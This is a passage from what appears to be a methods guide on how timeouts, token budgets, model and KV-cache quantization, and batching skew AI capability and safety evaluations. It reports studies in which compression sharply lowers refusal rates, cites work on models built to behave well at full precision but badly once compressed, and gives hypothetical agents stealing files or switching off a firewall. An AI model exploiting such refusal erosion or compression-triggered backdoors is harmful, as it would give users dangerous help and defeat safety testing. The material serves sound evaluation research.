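Evaluators can also set a timeout for each command. In AISI's example, each command may take at most three minutes of a 15-minute run, which prevents one hung command from using up all the agent's time. The same limit would stop a legitimate four-minute compilation, so evaluators need to check it against the longest command the task requires.

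### Turn and token limits

A limit on tokens or turns (calls to the model) applies equally to fast and slow machines. But the number of tokens and turns an agent uses also depends on the tools the evaluator provides. In *Aegis*, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) studied this with simulated jobs such as customer service and managing medical records. They allowed 20 turns and 20,000 tokens per task and checked that every task was solvable within those limits.

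With OpenAI's GPT-4.1, running out of turns or tokens accounted for 5 of 11 failures (45%) in a retail workload and 5 of 6 (83%) in a customer relationship management workload. Both percentages come from very few tasks. Across all five workloads, the limits accounted for 12 of 53 failures (23%). The paper also attributes 88% of retail failures to errors in using information. That figure and the 45% cannot both be right, and the paper's table of counts matches the 45%.

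In CRM, agents mostly ran out of tokens. One tool could return more than 200 customer cases, and to calculate an average, the agent had to copy the whole list into a second tool's input. In retail, agents mostly ran out of turns. They typically spent four to seven turns just fetching a customer's profile and orders.

Song and colleagues then changed the tools without changing the model or the limits. When the agent requested the cases, the system also calculated the average and returned both. In retail, a request for the profile also returned the orders. The agent then completed three of the five CRM tasks and three of the five retail tasks. Its earlier failures on those six tasks depended partly on how the evaluator had designed the tools, although the new tools also did some of the agent's work.

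A resource limit that has no effect on a weak agent can hold back a better one. In the medical workload, no run reached a limit at first, because agents usually stopped before they had found all of a patient's records. After Song and colleagues made the records easier to find, agents read more of them, and 4 of the 30 tasks ran out of resources.

The effect of a token limit also depends on how the harness counts tokens. By default, Inspect counts both input and output, and an agent normally rereads the whole conversation at every turn. If each turn adds 2,000 tokens to the conversation, the first turn uses 2,000, the second 4,000, and so on. The agent reaches a 500,000-token limit during its 22nd turn, when the conversation is only 44,000 tokens long. If the tools return more text and each turn adds 4,000 tokens, the agent completes only 15 turns. Inspect can instead count only output or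 give input a lower weight.

### Scoring an unfinished run

An evaluator needs a rule for scoring runs that end at a limit. Inspect scores whatever the agent has produced by then, and according to AISI the result is "nearly always" marked incorrect. Terminal-Bench and *cua-speedrun* grade the state the agent left behind, while *TML-Bench* and the SWE-bench tests above count the run as unsuccessful. These rules are reasonable for measuring ability. On a harmful task, however, "incorrect" means the agent did not complete the harm, and a reader may take that as evidence of safety.

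Suppose an evaluator asks an agent to steal files from a simulated company. The agent finds a password, logs in, and collects the files, but a timeout stops it before it sends them anywhere. If the scorer only checks whether the files arrived, this run gets the same score as a refusal.

Partial credit helps when a run stops early. AISI divides The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network, into 32 steps. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) scores it by the proportion of steps completed, so a run that stops after 16 steps gets 0.5 instead of 0. The score still measures only how far the agent got, so an agent that timed out after 16 steps gets the same score as one that gave up there.

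Reporting refusals, completions, failures and interrupted runs separately is more informative than reporting only a completion rate. For example, a model given 100 harmful tasks might refuse 30, complete 20, try and fail at 15, and reach a limit partway through 35. Its completion rate is 20%, but it would be 55% if every interrupted run had succeeded. The model also began to carry out 70 of the tasks. An evaluator who reports only the 20% hides both the uncertainty about what the model can do and the clear evidence of what it was willing to attempt.

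An interruption during a legitimate task can make the model look less safe. Suppose an agent installing an update switches off a firewall that blocks the download. It plans to switch the firewall back on at the end, but the run reaches its deadline first. A scorer that inspects the final state finds the firewall off and may label the agent's conduct unsafe. With five more minutes, the agent might have restored the firewall and passed.

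The agent may still deserve part of the blame. If it moves customer records between databases by deleting each batch before saving the copy, a timeout between the two steps destroys data. Real machines also crash, so a careful programmer would save the copy before deleting the original, or use a transaction, which applies either all of a set of changes or none. An evaluator can fairly criticise the agent for this unsafe order, but it would be wrong to report that the agent intended to destroy the records.

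The evaluator can investigate such a case only if the harness saves the final state, the last completed command and the reason the run ended. If the agent had written a plan that included switching the firewall back on, that is also useful evidence, though it does not prove that the agent would have done so.

### Token budgets and dangerous ability

Tests of hacking ability show that a small token budget can make a model seem less dangerous than it is. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, reports tests that AISI and the security company Irregular ran with unusually large budgets. Agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens per attempt.

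Success rose by about the same amount each time the token budget doubled. AISI gives a hypothetical example of a model that succeeds in 5% of attempts with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, a gain of roughly 5 percentage points per doubling. If a developer had decided to add safeguards once success reached 20%, the test with 2 million tokens would not have triggered them.

Small budgets particularly affect long tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability* found that the tokens an agent needs rise roughly in proportion to the time a skilled human would take. AISI estimates that an expert would need about 20 hours to complete the attack in The Last Ones, and no model it tested completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

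AISI also estimated the 80% time horizon for hacking tasks, which is the length of task, in expert time, that a model completes 80% of the time. For the strongest models, raising the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million increased the estimate from about 2 hours to 14. The 14-hour figure is uncertain because it is probably longer than any task AISI tested. The longest task in the set AISI described in May 2026 took an expert 12 hours.

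AISI sometimes deliberately keeps a smaller token budget. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that a limit of 2.5 million tokens makes results comparable over time. Without the limit, the newest models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon. AISI acknowledges that the limit understates what the models can do, so the scores are useful for tracking a trend but do not set an upper bound on what an attacker could achieve.

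McFadyen and colleagues found that all ten models they tested on short hacking tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens. But on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder set of programming problems, raising the budget from 16 million to 30 million tokens added only 0.3 points on average, and on HealthBench, a test of medical advice, all the models had levelled off by 16,000 tokens. The researchers reran any attempt in which a single reply took more than 90 minutes, so timeouts caused by slow servers did not affect these results.

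A higher token limit helps only if the model can use the extra tokens productively. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports that one model reached its token limit in about 81% of its failed tasks on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises. But when the researchers simulated a range of limits, much higher ones barely raised its success rate. The model seems to have used its tokens without making progress, so the limit rarely caused the failures, although an evaluator who saw only the 81% figure would probably have blamed it.

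The improvement in the stronger models matters for safety because the extra tokens are not very expensive. At the limit of 50 million tokens, AISI's hacking runs cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. That may be too expensive for an evaluator who runs hundreds of tasks several times, but an attacker who needs only one success could easily afford it.

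## Compressed models, compressed caches and batching

An evaluator who is short of memory often runs a compressed version of the model. Serving software can also compress the KV cache, and it often processes several requests together to save time. All of this changes the numbers in the model's calculations, which sometimes changes whether the model refuses, even when it receives the whole prompt and finishes its reply without reaching a limit.

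### Rounding a group of weights

Compression programs usually round weights in small groups, for example 64 at a time. Suppose the weights in one group range from −0.8 to 0.7. Four bits can represent sixteen values, so the program sets sixteen levels 0.1 apart, from −0.8 to 0.7, and replaces each weight with the nearest level. A weight of 0.234 becomes 0.2, a rounding error of −0.034, and no weight in this group moves by more than 0.05.

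The file must also record where each group's levels start and how far apart they are. If each number takes 16 bits, the two add 32 bits to a group of 64 weights, so a "4-bit" build uses 4.5 bits per weight. With groups of 32, it uses 5. Smaller groups help because one unusually large weight affects fewer others. If the group above also contained a weight of 3.0, the sixteen levels would be about 0.25 apart and the largest possible error would rise from 0.05 to 0.13.

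These errors slightly change the scores the model gives possible next tokens. The model still chooses a token that is far ahead, but if the first word of a refusal has a probability of 41% and the first word of a helpful answer has 40%, a small error can reverse their order, and the rest of the reply follows from that choice. Refusals are especially sensitive to these errors because the first few tokens mostly determine whether the model refuses.

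Several formats are in common use:

- GGUF is the file format of llama.cpp and Ollama. Its builds have names such as Q8_0, Q4_K_M and Q2_K, where the digit is the approximate number of bits per weight.
- AWQ uses sample text to decide how to rescale the weights before rounding them, usually to 4 bits.
- GPTQ also uses sample text, but to choose the rounded values themselves.
- MXFP4 stores each weight as a 4-bit floating-point number, whose levels are not evenly spaced.

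### When quality holds and refusal falls

Developers often check that a compressed build still writes well and assume it is still as safe. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tests this assumption on 51 combinations of model and format, using six models with about 1 to 7 billion weights. The study includes GGUF builds at up to seven levels of precision and 11 AWQ and GPTQ builds at 4 bits. It compares each build with the 16-bit version of the same model or, where there was none, with the most precise version tested.

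The quality score in the table is BERTScore, which measures how close a text is in meaning to a reference answer. In 9 of the 51 combinations, this score fell by less than 2 points or improved, while the refusal rate fell by 12 to 68 points. Seven of the 11 AWQ and GPTQ builds are among these nine.

| Model | Format | Change in quality (points) | Change in refusal rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
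| Llama 3.2 1B | GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 |
| Mistral 7B | AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Q3_K_S | +1.0 | −13.6 |
| Mistral 7B | GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Q2_K | +2.4 | −12.3 |

The GGUF builds changed much less at moderate compression. At Q4_K_M, the refusal rate according to a judge model changed by at most 2.73 points for any of the six models, about the same as the maximum of 2.60 points at Q8_0. These figures are not directly comparable with the table, which uses a separate measure that the paper calls direct refusal. Refusal rates can depend heavily on the measure used. For Mistral 7B at Q4_K_M, a phrase search and the judge gave rates 65 points apart. At Q3_K_S, no judged rate changed by more than 8.2 points, which does not fully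 support the fall of 13.6 points in the table. Judged rates changed by more than 50 points in at least one AWQ build and at least one GPTQ build.

Compression alone may not explain the very large falls. Kadadekar ran the GGUF builds under Ollama and the AWQ and GPTQ builds under other software. Judging by the number of builds in each format, the baselines were also GGUF builds, so the format and the serving software changed together. The quality scores also look suspect, because rounding the weights of Llama 3.2 1B should not improve its writing by 8 points.

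Banterhearts' *Technical Report 136* (2026), a self-published report with no named author, shows how much the serving software might affect results. It tested three small models on the same prompts, using Ollama at 4 and 8 bits and vLLM and TGI at 16 bits. On AdvBench, a set of plainly harmful requests, Llama 3.2 1B refused 88% to 95% of requests under Ollama but 54% under vLLM and TGI. Compression is an unlikely explanation, because an 8-bit build is normally very close to the original. Banterhearts suspects the chat template, the markers that the software places around each message, but did not test this.

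With the report's adversarial requests included, Llama 3.2 1B refused about 97% of requests under Ollama at 8 bits and 52% under vLLM, a gap of 45 points. The gap for Llama 3.2 3B was about 10 points. If the same effect was present in Kadadekar's study, it could account for much of the fall in the 1B model and perhaps half in the 3B model. This estimate is rough, because AWQ and GPTQ ran under other software, and Banterhearts counted refusals with a phrase search that agreed poorly with a judge model. The two works also use the same four safety tests and the same type of laptop graphics card, so they may not be independent.

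Kadadekar proposes a screening score that measures how much the openings of a model's refusals change after compression. It flagged all nine builds in the table and one borderline case, and it left 23 of the 45 compressed builds in a low-risk group. Kadadekar warns that the score was fitted to these same builds and needs recalibration for others. The score also saves little work, because an evaluator must collect replies to harmful requests from both the original and compressed builds to calculate it, and could score those replies directly.

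### Isolating the rounding error

Kaya ran the original models and their 4-bit copies in the same serving software, so the software didn't change along with the precision. The study covers Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen3-4B. One test gave the models 400 adversarial prompts that Kaya had held back while developing the study. Another had them continue a reply that had already begun to comply with a harmful request.

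Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0% of the adversarial prompts in its original form and 34.8% at 4 bits, a drop of 10.3 points before rounding. The original complied with 54 prompts that the 4-bit copy did not, and the reverse happened on 13. The copy also refused more harmless requests worded like adversarial ones (15.2%, compared with 9.5% for the original), so it had not become better at recognising harm. Kaya had not planned this comparison, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

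In the continuation test, a judge model found harm in 18.0% of the original Qwen2.5-3B's replies and 24.2% of the 4-bit copy's. Human labels showed a larger rise of 19.4 points, with a wide 95% interval of 6.0 to 33.4 points. Part of the disagreement between the judge and the human labels comes from replies that the output cap cut short, as described earlier.

Qwen3-4B showed no significant shift in either test. On the 200 adversarial prompts used for development, its 4-bit copy complied 10 points more often than the original. On the 400 held-out prompts, the difference shrank to 3.8 points and was not significant after correction for multiple tests. Researchers who tested only the first 200 prompts could have reported a large effect.

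To find out what caused the two shifts, Kaya used a series of controls:

1. **Repeat the original.** Running the same weights again on 100 prompts gave identical text every time, so the software added no variation.
2. **Test an 8-bit copy.** Its rounding errors are far smaller. Even so, only 7% to 35% of its replies in the continuation test matched the original's exactly, and 3% to 10% of the labels changed. The changes went in both directions and nearly cancelled out, so no model's overall rate moved by more than 1.2 points. A new label on a single prompt is therefore poor evidence that compression has made a model more or less safe.
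3. **Put the rounded weights into a 16-bit build.** This copy had the rounding errors but did not use 4-bit storage. It reproduced both shifts, which suggests that the changed weights caused them and not the software's handling of 4-bit files.
4. **Shuffle the errors.** Kaya moved the errors around within each group, so every group had the same errors attached to different weights.
5. **Use random errors.** Random numbers of the same overall size replaced the real errors.
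6. **Reverse the errors.** A weight that had moved down by 0.034 moved up by 0.034 instead.
7. **Halve and double the errors.** This tests whether a larger error of the same pattern has a larger effect.

The table shows what would happen to the example weight of 0.234 and how each build's behaviour changed.

| Build | 0.234 becomes | Qwen2.5-3B: change in harmful continuations | Llama-3.2-3B: change in compliance |
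|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit copy | 0.235 | +0.7 | −1.3 |
| Real 4-bit copy | 0.200 | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Half the error | 0.217 | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Double the error | 0.166 | +10.7 | −17.8 |
| Reversed error | 0.268 | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Three shuffled copies | Varies | +2.7, −1.8, +0.9 | −7.3, −1.0, −6.0 |
| Three random copies | Varies | +2.0, +1.1, −2.5 | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 |

The shifts in the six shuffled and random copies average close to zero for both models (+0.4 and −1.1 points). The effect of the real error grows with its size and seems to change direction when the error is reversed. Neither reversed copy differs significantly from the original, but both differ clearly from the real 4-bit copy. Kaya concludes that each shift depends on the specific pattern of rounding error, and that disturbances of that size do not all push these models in the same direction.

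Some individual copies changed much more than the average. One random copy of Llama-3.2-3B complied 6.5 points more often than the original, and one shuffled copy complied 7.3 points less often. The six results have a standard deviation of about 5 points, and the real 4-bit copy is less than two standard deviations from their mean. Real rounding error may therefore disrupt Llama no more than an unlucky random error of the same size. Six copies are too few to settle this, but either way an evaluator cannot predict a build's refusal rate from its number of bits.

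Standard quality checks would probably miss some of these shifts. Kaya measured the probability each build assigned to the original model's replies to harmless prompts. With half the real error, this measure hardly changed for Llama-3.2-3B, but compliance fell by 5.8 points. MXFP4 scored worst on this measure for all three models, yet it left Qwen2.5-3B's rate of harmful continuations almost unchanged (−0.7 points).

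Among the other formats, AWQ reproduced Qwen2.5-3B's shift (+4.8 points) but not Llama's (+1.0). Q4_K_M produced no significant shift in either model, although it changed the labels of 12% to 16% of prompts.

### Where the two studies agree and differ

Both studies found little net change in refusal at Q4_K_M. They also found that quality measures do not reliably reveal a change in refusal, so Kadadekar and Kaya both recommend testing the safety of each compressed build directly. Q4_K_M may still have small effects, since Kaya's 95% intervals include shifts of about 4 points in one direction for Qwen2.5-3B and 6 points for Llama-3.2-3B.

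Kadadekar and Kaya differ most clearly on Llama 3.2 3B, which both tested. Kadadekar reports that its refusal rate fell by 21 to 23 points under AWQ and GPTQ. Kaya found almost no change in compliance under AWQ and a 5.2-point decrease under GPTQ, which suggests more refusal. The studies used different prompts and separately made builds, so both results could be correct. Kaya's result is more convincing on the narrower question of what rounding does, because the original and compressed copies ran in the same software.

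Both studies have a single author and cover only small models, up to 7 billion weights in Kadadekar's and 4 billion in Kaya's, so neither shows how compression affects a model with hundreds of billions of weights. Both also rely mostly on model judges. Kadadekar had Claude Sonnet 4 label 11,470 replies a second time, and it agreed with the first judge on 89.9% of them, but two models can make the same mistakes. Kaya labelled 800 replies by hand, but only for the continuation test, and the main judge in that study was itself a 4-bit model.

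### Rounding the KV cache

Serving software can round the KV cache while leaving the weights alone. For Llama 3.1 8B at its full context length, 4-bit entries would shrink the cache from 16 GiB to a little over 4 GiB. The software rounds each key and value as the model produces it, using levels whose spacing depends on the number of bits b:

spacing = (largest value − smallest value) / (2ᵇ − 1)

For values from −0.8 to 0.7, the spacing is 0.1 at 4 bits, 0.21 at 3 bits and 0.5 at 2 bits.

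*Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou, 2026) tested eleven models with 3.8 to 72 billion weights. Most of its experiments simulated the rounding, and a classifier model labelled the replies. For six of the models, the table gives the share of 520 AdvBench requests that each refused.

| Model | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
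| Gemma 2 9B | 99.0% | 99.0% | 98.8% | 98.3% | 8.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 93.1% | 92.9% | 94.4% | 96.3% | 40.6% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 98.8% | 99.0% | 99.0% | 98.1% | 1.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 63.1% | 63.3% | 61.9% | 63.5% | 17.7% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 93.8% | 94.2% | 91.9% | 47.7% | 14.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 99.0% | 99.0% | 10.0% | 19.4% | 20.2% |

Llama 3.1 8B refused more harmful requests with a 3-bit cache than with a 16-bit one, but its refusals of safe prompts also rose, from 7.6% to 30.4%, so it had become worse at telling safe requests from harmful ones. An evaluator who tested only harmful requests would miss this and conclude that compressing the cache made the model safer. With a 2-bit cache, it refused only 40.6% of the harmful requests but 85.2% of the safe prompts.

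Some of the lowest refusal rates come from models that had stopped working. For Qwen2.5 7B, perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose from 6.5 at 16 bits to about 45,000 at 4 bits. A model in that state probably writes nonsense, so a "complied" label does not show that it gave dangerous help.

Xu and colleagues emphasise Mistral 7B as a case of hidden damage, because at 4 bits it lost 15.2% of its original refusals while its perplexity rose by only 3%. The 15.2% figure counts only changes from refusal to compliance. The model originally refused 328 of the 520 requests. At 4 bits, it complied with 50 of those but refused 44 others that it had originally complied with, so total refusals fell by 6. This looks much like what Kaya saw in 8-bit copies, where many labels changed but the overall rate barely moved. Offsetting changes cannot explain the large falls at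 2 bits.

Results at the same number of bits can also vary widely with the rounding method. A few positions in the cache hold unusually large values, which stretch the range and leave few levels for everything else. Xu and colleagues kept the first two layers of Qwen2.5 7B's cache at 16 bits and rounded the rest to 4. This reduced the share of refusals that turned into compliance from 90.3% to 1.9% and used 7% more cache memory. For Gemma 2 9B at 2 bits, giving each group of 64 values its own spacing between levels reduced the share from about 92% to 2.7%.

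Even "8-bit" is ambiguous. In the simulation, an 8-bit cache turned 0.2% of Qwen2.5 7B's refusals into compliance, while vLLM's own two 8-bit floating-point formats turned 7.1% and 30.3%. These floating-point formats use some of their bits to cover a wider range of values, which leaves fewer for precision.

### Batching and the order of addition

The requests in a batch do not share any text, but the size of the batch can change the order in which the GPU adds numbers. Because the GPU rounds after each step, adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different sum.

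Suppose a machine keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it gets 1,004 and rounds to 1,000. Adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it first adds 4 and 4 to get 8 and then adds 1,000, it gets 1,008 and rounds to 1,010. A graphics card keeps more digits, so the order of addition makes a much smaller difference, but it can still change which of two almost tied tokens the model picks, even at temperature zero, where the model always picks the most likely token.

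*A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) measured how often batching changes a safety result. The first experiment used three models with 1 to 3 billion weights and batches of up to 32 requests. Under automatic scoring, labels changed on 0.51% of safety prompts and 0.14% of ability questions. One reviewer then checked 63 candidate changes by hand and found that only 17 were genuine. Most of the rest were scoring errors, such as counting a reworded refusal as a change. The corrected rate is about 0.16% overall.

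This correction removes most of the apparent difference between safety and ability, although the reviewer did not check the ability questions in the same way. In a larger test of 15 models, safety and ability labels changed at nearly equal rates. The rate for safety labels ranged from zero to 2.39% across models, and models whose text changed more often under batching also had more label changes. These labels came from automatic phrase matching, so the true rates may again be lower.

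To test whether the order of arithmetic was responsible, Kadadekar reran 55 of the changes with standard vLLM and with a setting that makes the calculation independent of batch size. Standard vLLM reproduced only 22 of them, perhaps because the original runs used different equipment. With the batch-independent setting, no label changed and the text stayed identical. This is strong evidence that the order of arithmetic caused the reproduced changes for these prompts on this software and graphics card.

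If batching changes 0.16% of labels, it should change about one label in a set of 500 safety prompts. It is therefore unlikely to explain a gap of several points between two models, unless one of them is unusually sensitive to batching. It matters more when a claim depends on a single reply, such as a report that a model once complied with a dangerous request. Someone who reruns that prompt outside a batch may get a refusal even though the original report was accurate.

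### The same model or a different one

Suppose an evaluator tests a 4-bit build of Llama-3.2-3B and reports that the model complies with 34.8% of adversarial prompts, when the original complies with 45.0%. Meta trained and released the 16-bit weights, and the evaluator rounded them only to save memory. For anyone who wants to know about Meta's model, it is reasonable to call the 10-point difference a measurement error.

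This view works particularly well for plainly broken builds. Kaya had to exclude a GPTQ build of Qwen2.5-3B because it gave extremely low probabilities to normal replies. That build's refusal rate would be weak evidence of how Qwen2.5-3B itself behaves.

It is also reasonable to say that the 4-bit build is a different model and that the evaluator measured it correctly. Its weights differ from the original's, and Kaya's 16-bit copy with the same rounded weights behaved in much the same way, so more memory alone would not restore the original behaviour. When developers change a model's weights through further training, people treat the result as a new version and test it again. Anyone who downloads the 4-bit build gets its refusals, whatever the original would have done. Earlier research that Kaya cites shows that an attacker can design a model to behave well at full precision and badly once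 compressed, and a test of the original alone would miss that attack.

For safety testing, it is usually better to treat a compressed build as a separate model, because wrongly assuming that it refuses the same requests as the original could have serious consequences. An evaluator who can run only the compressed build can still report a sound result about that build, but the result supports a claim about the original only if a comparison shows that the two behave alike on the same kind of prompt.

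Unlike model compression, cache rounding and batching leave the weights unchanged. Llama 3.1 8B refuses 30.4% of safe prompts with a 3-bit cache, but the rate returns to 7.6% if an operator restores the 16-bit cache. Calling the 3-bit setup a different model would be misleading, but its users would still have received the extra refusals.

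## Telling a resource effect from model behaviour

When a run fails near a limit, an evaluator can usually find out whether the limit caused the failure. Checking the run's records takes the least work. A few extra requests can then test the equipment, and repeating the whole evaluation with a higher limit takes the most work.

### Records that separate the causes

For every request, the harness should save the raw reply, the stop reason, the token counts and the number of retries. For an agent, it should also save the elapsed time, the final state and the exit code of each command. It should also record the context window size reported by the running server.

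Jamil and Schmitt (2026), in *TAF-MED*, tested whether eight models give medication advice to people who have said they will treat themselves. They saved the stop reason, token use and retry count for each of 12,000 replies, so they could tell that their 2,000-token cap had cut off only four replies, all from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

With such records, an evaluator can sort failures by probable cause.

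| Record | Probable cause | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped at the output cap, no answer | Reasoning used up the cap | Raise the cap |
| Server processed fewer prompt tokens than the harness sent | Software shortened the prompt | Marker test |
| Exit code 137 | Forced kill, often for memory | The container's count of memory kills |
| Timeout after few tokens | Slow server or long waits | Repeat on a faster or quieter server |
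| Timeout after many tokens, with repeated text | A loop | Raise the limit, which should change little |
| Normal stop, wrong answer | The model's own error | Marker test, in case input was missing |

Exit code 137 is 128 plus 9, and 9 is the number of Linux's forced-kill signal. The harness or another program can send this signal, so the code alone does not prove that memory ran out.

Grouping different failures into one category hides their causes. In *Seeking in Space*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had 23 models explore photographs of real rooms and answer questions about distances and directions. They count a reply as truncated if it falls into repetition, reaches its output limit or times out. In one setting, 62.8% of the replies from Qwen3.5-9B were truncated, but this figure does not separate the three causes, which need different remedies. In *V-ICAL Bench*, where agents learn games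 from video demonstrations, Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026) track timeouts, repeated invalid actions, token overflows and early terminations separately.

The evaluator should also compare the records with the stated settings. In *UniACE*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) ran several agent benchmarks in a shared harness and set a limit of 20 steps for each agent. Yet DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged 34.6 steps on one set of customer-service tasks, so either the limit counted something else on those tasks or it was not applied.

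Evaluators who save raw replies can check the scorer without running the model again. If they save only the scores, they might mistake a scoring problem for a server fault. Kimi-VL, one of the models that Liu and colleagues tested, often left a required field out of its replies. On questions asked without pictures, it scored 6.5% when the researchers enforced the format strictly and 33.1% when they accepted replies that lacked the field but contained answers.

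The Sokoban runs showed that a "timeout" record does not establish that the time limit caused the failure. Zhu and colleagues use language models to read the logs of failed runs and assign causes. This makes it practical to sort thousands of runs, but the logs contain no evidence of what the agent would have done with more time.

### A marker in the prompt

A server may shorten a prompt without warning the harness. To detect this, the evaluator can send a test prompt of the same length as the real ones, with a random six-digit code at the start and a request to repeat it at the end. A guess would be right one time in a million, so a correct reply is strong evidence that the code reached the model.

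A wrong reply is harder to interpret because the model may have received the code and failed to find it, or may have declined to repeat text from its system prompt. Evaluators can run two controls, one with the same request in a short prompt and one with the long prompt in a window known to be large enough. If the model returns the code in both controls but not under the test settings, the software has probably removed it.

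A single code at the start won't detect cuts elsewhere, so the evaluator can place different codes in the system prompt, at several points in the document and in the last message. If the early codes are missing, the software cut text from the front. If only the middle codes are missing, it cut text from the middle. Asking for the codes again at the end of a long reply can reveal whether the server deleted old text while the model was writing.

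The test can give false reassurance with software that selects passages by relevance. Asking for the code leads the software to select the passage that contains it, so the model can return the code even if most of the document is missing. Software that summarises the document may likewise keep an odd-looking code and omit a safety instruction. Asking about several ordinary details is a better test for these systems.

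The marker test should also be separate from the scored tasks, because stray text can end up in the answer. In *Can LLMs Separate Pasted Artifacts from User Speech?*, Panthi, Yeamin and Abdelfattah (2026) asked 20 models to edit a pasted text and added a casual remark on the line below it. The remark appeared in the edited text in 7.7% to 66.7% of cases, depending on the model.

Liu and colleagues ran a similar probe in which they knew which images were missing from the model's context. As an agent moved through the rooms, the harness kept only the first image and the eight most recent ones. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra could give the location of 91.4% of the objects whose images were still in its context, but only 14.6% of those whose images had been dropped.

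### A known solution under the same limits

Running a correct solution in the same sandbox, with the same memory and time, tests the equipment without the model. If that solution fails, a model's failure on the same task is weak evidence about the model.

Liu and colleagues checked whether the shortest route that reveals all the evidence in each episode fit within their 40-step limit. In 7 of 234 episodes it did not, so no agent could have seen everything it needed, and the researchers excluded these episodes from the main results. On the 32 questions in these episodes, GPT-6.1 Terra scored 93.8% when shown the ideal route but 25.0% when it explored by itself, compared with 55.1% by itself in the main results. Including the seven episodes would have counted some unavoidable failures as poor exploration.

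Many agent benchmarks already include the reference actions this check needs. Zhu and colleagues replay a benchmark's reference actions to find the correct final state of a task. An evaluator who replays them under the agent's own time and memory limits gets a known-solution check for little extra work. It is best to repeat the replay with as many containers running as in the real evaluation, because a solution that finishes in time on a quiet machine may time out on a busy one.

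A script can replay successfully under limits that leave an agent too little room to search for a solution. The replay also doesn't test the model's context window or output cap, because a script uses neither. The transcript of a successful agent run can be used to check these limits and the time limit. Its longest reply should fit under the output cap, the whole conversation should fit in the context window, and the token count divided by the machine's speed in tokens per second should fit in the time limit.

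Safety tests often have no correct solution to run, but the evaluator can still test the scorer on replies whose correct labels are known. A useful set contains a full refusal, a harmful answer, the same harmful answer cut off at the output limit, and an empty reply. If the scorer labels the empty reply a refusal, every server fault that produces an empty reply will make the model look safer.

### Raising one limit at a time

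The most direct test is to repeat the evaluation with a higher limit and everything else unchanged, then keep raising the limit until the score stops changing. Doubling the limit each time covers a wide range in a few steps. The evaluator also has to watch the other limits, as this invented example with 100 tasks shows.

| Time limit | Tasks solved | Runs ended by timeout | Runs ended by the output cap |
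|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 40 | 35 | 5 |
| 30 minutes | 46 | 18 | 14 |
| 60 minutes | 48 | 6 | 24 |
| 120 minutes | 48 | 0 | 29 |

The score levels off at 48, but 29 runs now stop at the output cap instead, so the first two columns alone don't show that the model has reached the limit of its ability. The evaluator has to raise the cap next. Even a true plateau applies only to this model and these tasks.

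Changing several settings together makes the result hard to interpret. Jamil and Schmitt collected replies twice, the second time with settings, including temperature and output cap, matched as closely as possible across models. In the third turn of the conversations, GPT-5.4's rate of unsafe replies fell by 19.2 percentage points to 56.0% in the second collection, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's was unchanged. It is unclear from this comparison which setting mattered for GPT-5.4, and the provider could also have changed the model between collections. The researchers sensibly based their main results on the second collection alone.

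Liu and colleagues tested whether models explore with a purpose by comparing each model's own exploration with a random walk of 40 steps. The model could use every view from the random walk, but when it explored for itself it kept only the first image and the last eight. This gave the random walk an advantage, so for a cleaner comparison the researchers replayed the same walk with the same restriction on views.

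| Model | Own exploration | Random walk, all views | Same walk, restricted views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 74.0% | 70.1% | 61.7% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 68.7% | 61.8% | 43.2% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 55.1% | 61.4% | 37.8% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 40.3% | 54.0% | 46.5% |

With unequal memory, Terra seems to explore 6.3 points worse than a random walk. With equal memory, it does 17.3 points better, so its apparent failure to explore came from the memory limit. Luna does worse than the random walk in both comparisons, which suggests that the cause is its own choice of where to look.

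The replay works well because the agent's path stays the same. An agent restarted with a higher limit may take a different path from the beginning. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) found in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* that repeated runs of the same agent often diverge within the first few percent of their tokens. If an agent fails a task with a 15-minute limit and passes with a 30-minute limit, it may have passed because it started with a better idea rather than because it had more time.

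To test whether the limit determined the outcome of a particular run, the evaluator can save the agent's state at the limit and let the run continue. The evaluator can also run the agent once with the higher limit and score the same run at the lower one, as Gao and colleagues did with output caps. Neither method shows how the agent would have planned if it had been given a different deadline.

To tell a resource effect from model behaviour, the evaluator can vary the announced limit and the enforced limit separately. If the model does better when only the enforced limit rises, the limit was cutting off its work. If its behaviour changes when only the announced limit rises, the model was responding to what it had been told. Cognition's enlarged but capped context window was an informal version of the second test. When a resource constraint changes the model's arithmetic instead of cutting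 off its work, as compression does, the equivalent control is a random disturbance of equal size, like those Kaya used.

### Counting the tasks that change

An evaluator who runs the same tasks under two resource limits needs to know whether the difference in results could be due to chance. A paired test checks this by comparing each task's result under one limit with its result under the other. For example, an evaluator might run 100 tasks under the usual memory limit and again with memory to spare, then compare the two results for each task.

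| | Solved with headroom | Failed with headroom |
|---|---|---|
| Solved under the usual limit | 47 | 3 |
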